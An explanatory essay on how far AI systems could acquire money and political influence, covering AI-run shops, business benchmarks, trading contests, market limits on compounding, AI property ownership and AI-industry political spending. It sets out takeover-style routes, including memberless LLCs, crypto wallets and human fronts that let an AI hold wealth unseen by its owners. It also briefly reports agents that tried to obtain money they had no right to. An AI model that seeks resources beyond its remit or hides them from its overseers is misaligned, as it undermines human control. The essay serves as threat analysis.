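Andon Labs saw the same eagerness to please in the agents running its other vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) stated that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular human intervention. By the end of that year, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, leading models could run a machine profitably.

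### Larger businesses and new ones

The company then gave an AI agent called Luna a store to run in San Francisco. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Luna received a budget of $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the merchandise and interviewed and hired staff. By August 2026, the store had made sales but no profit. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month on a three-year lease. The total of $270,000 is nearly three times Luna's budget.

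One of the workers came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look for the policy. Luna also depended on Andon Labs for its power over the staff. Andon Labs owns the business, signed the lease and legally employs the workers, and its own people reviewed and carried out the dismissal.

Starting a business from nothing has been harder. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible. Its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue after 72 hours. Most of the agents chose to be inactive most of the time. Together they spent about $360 on purchases, while running the models cost about $2,800, nearly eight times as much. Some agents also tried to obtain money they had no right to, and the experimenters cancelled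 those attempts.

In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a similar test in which AI systems from three companies thought of their own businesses and opened them to real customers. The 15 businesses it lists, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes, all lost money.

| Maker of the AI | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | $89 |
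| Anthropic | 11 | $203 |
| Google | 1 | $256 |

According to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a page of AI-written summaries, each AI-run business had $1,000 and 77 hours. OpenAI's model lost the least because it spent the least, not because it sold anything. Few human founders make a profit in three days either, so the test is a better measure of how well AI can make money quickly than of what a business might earn in a year. But an AI that needed money before its owners noticed might have only days.

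AI agents do better when someone else has already found the goods and the buyers. In April 2026, Anthropic let Claude buy and sell real belongings for 69 employees, and no humans took part in the bargaining. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports 186 deals for goods worth $4,000 in total. Anthropic ran four versions of the marketplace, and some performed much better than others, but the participants couldn't tell. A superintelligence that won slightly better terms in every deal might therefore make a lot of money without anyone complaining. However, the employees had little reason to look closely, because the deals averaged only about $21.

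In September 2026, Andon Labs offered a preview of Pion, a system that gives AI agents access to email, telephones and bank accounts so that they can run other people's companies. These companies may soon provide longer records of AI earning money.

### Trading with real money

Trading avoids many of these difficulties, since a trader needs no shop, staff or customers. The research lab Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena to find out whether language models could trade with little guidance, an aim it set out in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Six models received $10,000 each in the autumn of 2025 and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances:

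| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 MAX | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together the models lost about 30 per cent of their money. GPT-5 lost 59 per cent by these figures, although Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives 63 per cent. In the next season, which ended in December 2025, a version of Grok gained an average of 12 per cent in two weeks and made money in all four competitions, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*.

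Two weeks are too short to separate skill from luck, so the results don't show that Grok could keep gaining 12 per cent every two weeks, which would give it 19 times its original money after a year. If eight traders each had an even chance of profit in four independent competitions, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one made money in all four. These competitions weren't independent, because they took place in the same two weeks. The models are also now old, so their losses are weak evidence of what current systems could do.

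### Why money can't keep doubling

The worry about a trading superintelligence depends on compounding. If wealth doubles every d months, then after t months it is

W(t) = W0 × 2^(t/d)

Starting with $1 million and doubling every month gives

$1 million × 2²⁰ ≈ $1.05 trillion

after 20 months. Seven more doublings would bring it to $134 trillion, more than all the world's listed shares were worth in 2024. The formula works only if the trader can invest the last billion as profitably as the first million.

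Markets don't allow this, because a large purchase pushes up the price the buyer pays. Traders often estimate this extra cost as proportional to the square root of the order's share of daily trading. If Q is the amount traded, V the market's daily volume, e the gain the trader expects before this cost and k a constant,

profit = Q × (e − k × √(Q/V))

Suppose e and k are both 3 per cent. A trader with little money gains almost 3 per cent a day, enough to double that money in a little over a month. But profit peaks when Q is four-ninths of V. In a market with a volume of $1 billion a day, that peak is about $4.4 million a day.

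Even with an equally large advantage in 100 such markets, the trader could use only about $44 billion and would earn about $112 billion a year. Growing from $44 billion to $1 trillion would take more than eight years, compared with less than five months at the original pace. This example overstates the trader's likely earnings, since other traders would copy the method or stop making the mistakes it exploits.

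Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, the most successful trading fund on record, ran into this limit. It used mathematical models to earn an average of about 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, a rate that would double money about every 16 months. Renaissance kept the fund to around $10 billion by paying out the profits, because its methods would have worked less well with more money. Its managers and investors became extremely rich but owned only a small part of the stock market.

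Trading partners can also refuse to continue. Market-makers offer worse prices to customers who usually know more than they do, and bookmakers limit the bets of gamblers who win too often. Banks and brokers have to check their customers' identities, which would especially hinder an AI acting for itself. In the *Superintelligence 8* discussion, one participant predicted that if an AI dominated trading, buyers would have to come to the exchange in person and sign paper forms.

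Exchanges and regulators have intervened over much smaller sums. When the price of nickel more than doubled within hours in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange halted the market and cancelled about $12 billion of trades. In July 2025 India's securities regulator temporarily barred the American trading firm Jane Street from the country's securities markets and seized about $570 million of what it called unlawful gains. Jane Street denied manipulating the market. A trader holding a tenth of the world's shares would attract far more attention.

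None of these limits would prevent an AI from making a few billion dollars, if it traded well enough and gained access to the market. That could pay for a large data centre or a political campaign, but not for most of the world's factories. A business that sells something useful can grow larger than a trader, since its customers also gain from the exchange, but it must produce and deliver what it sells.

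### Whether an AI can own anything

Money in a bank belongs to a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation the law treats as one. No major legal system treats an AI as a person. Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. If an AI earned $1 million for its operator, the operator would own the money, and the AI couldn't go to court to claim it.

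Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that existing American law might let a computer program do something very close to owning property. A person would set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that requires the company to follow the program's decisions, and then leave the company. The company would have no members, but it would still be a legal person with a bank account, and the program would control it.

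Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern suggests that the founder could write the operating agreement to avoid this in some states, or set up two companies that own each other. The lawyer Matthew Scherer, among others, doubts that courts would accept this reading of the law. A judge who learned of such a company could freeze its property, and legislators could close the loophole. American banks must also generally identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it. Bayern's proposal is therefore more useful to an AI that hides behind a helpful founder than to one that wants open recognition.

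A person or program with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it without a bank's permission. The best-known AI with a wallet is Truth Terminal, a chatbot built by Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, who let it post on the social network X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year a stranger created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, and Truth Terminal promoted it. GOAT's total value briefly passed $1 billion, and supporters had sent Truth Terminal's wallet enough tokens to make its holdings worth more than $1 million on paper.

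Truth Terminal is some of the clearest evidence that an AI can attract money through its own words. But Ayrey controlled the wallet, and Truth Terminal benefited from a craze among people who enjoyed the idea of a rich chatbot. Selling all its tokens at once would also have lowered their price, so they could buy less than their paper value suggested. Many suppliers accept only ordinary money, so an AI would have to convert its tokens through an exchange that checks identities. The companies that issue the main dollar-linked tokens can also freeze them.

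Human allies of the kind Karnofsky describes could get around many of these barriers by acting as fronts for the AI. But a front would legally own the money and could keep it or demand a larger share, and the AI couldn't sue.

### What AI companies earn and spend

AI companies have none of these legal problems, and they already earn much more than any AI has earned in a test. OpenAI's finance chief gave its annualised revenue (usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) as $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic put its figure at $14 billion in February 2026. These figures come from the companies and are unaudited. Later press reports in 2026 gave considerably higher figures for both companies, often citing unnamed sources.

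OpenAI's revenue grew tenfold in two years, doubling about every seven months. That is exceptionally fast for a business of its size, but much slower than the monthly doubling in the compounding example. At OpenAI's growth rate, annual revenue of $20 billion would pass $1 trillion in about three and a half years. No company had reached that level by 2025.

OpenAI can't freely use its revenue to buy influence. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company had revenue of about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $2.5 billion more cash than it took in. That November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had committed about $1.4 trillion to data centres over eight years. The company therefore depends on investors, who expect it to spend their money on chips and power.

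Claude and ChatGPT do much of the work that customers pay for, but the revenue belongs to Anthropic and OpenAI. An AI might still influence how a company spends it by advising managers or handling purchases. The more decisions the company delegates, the less an outsider could learn from legal ownership about who is in control.

### Political spending in 2025 and 2026

AI companies and their owners already spend money on politics. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on US federal lobbying, according to their disclosures, while Meta spent more than $26 million across all its interests, not just AI. This money pays for lobbyists to meet officials, draft proposals and explain how a law would affect the company. The sums are tiny for companies of this size, so a much richer AI company could easily spend more.

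In 2025 many technology companies wanted Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws as part of a larger bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed. In December President Trump ordered the justice department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

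Wealthy supporters of the industry also began spending on elections. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The committee said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety bill. A month after the committee targeted him, New York's governor signed the act, after it was changed to be more acceptable to the industry.

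AI companies don't all want the same laws, so their political spending can partly cancel out. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Companies' spending would no longer cancel out in this way if a single company or AI had most of the money.

Elon Musk, who owns much of xAI, spent more than anyone else, putting over $250 million into the 2024 election, mainly to help Trump. He then received a powerful position in the new administration. He and groups he financed also spent more than $20 million on an April 2025 race for Wisconsin's supreme court, which their candidate lost by about ten percentage points. By June he had left the government and was quarrelling publicly with the president. His money had helped him get the position, but he couldn't keep it once the president no longer wanted him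 there.

All of this spending reflects the aims of owners and managers. There is no documented case of an AI deciding by itself to finance a candidate or hire a lobbyist. An AI would need a company or a human donor to do either, and American law forbids giving money to candidates in another person's name.

### How much policy money can buy

Political scientists disagree about how strongly money affects policy, partly because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of whether donations changed legislators' votes. In three cases out of four, donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite effect. The researchers also asked why companies spent so little on campaigns if donations could bring them policies worth billions.

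Money seems better at getting meetings with officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. They randomly chose whether each request described the people attending as donors or as local residents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if they expected donors. The random assignment makes this strong evidence that donating buys access, but it doesn't show that the meetings changed anyone's mind.

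Lobbying can pay extremely well on narrow questions that few voters follow. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz studied a 2004 US tax break on profits that companies brought home from abroad. Companies that lobbied for it saved about $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. The figure comes from a successful campaign, so it leaves out money spent on lobbying that fails.

In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the preferences of average Americans, richer Americans and interest groups. Once they accounted for the other groups' views, they found that average citizens had almost no measurable influence, while the rich and organised business had a lot. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agree about most policies. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that when the two disagreed, the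 rich got their way only 53 per cent of the time.

These studies suggest that a very rich AI company could get meetings with almost anyone, shape technical rules and often delay laws it disliked. It would have more trouble winning a public fight over something voters cared about. The studies don't cover a donor with hundreds of times as much money as all its opponents, because no such donor has existed. A few billion dollars could buy much more influence in smaller or poorer countries.

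Money can also bring power without any change in the law. A company could buy newspapers, power stations or firms that an army depends on, although it would need far more productive capital to outgrow the rest of the world. The government might also come to rely on the taxes the company pays, as in the gradual disempowerment scenario. The East India Company used its wealth to hire soldiers, but modern states generally don't let companies keep armies.

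A government can refuse a rich supplier if it has other suppliers, as the American government did in its dispute with Anthropic. If a single company ran the only AI that could manage the tax system or defend the army's computers, dropping that company would hurt the government more than the company. The company could then ask for large concessions without paying any politician.
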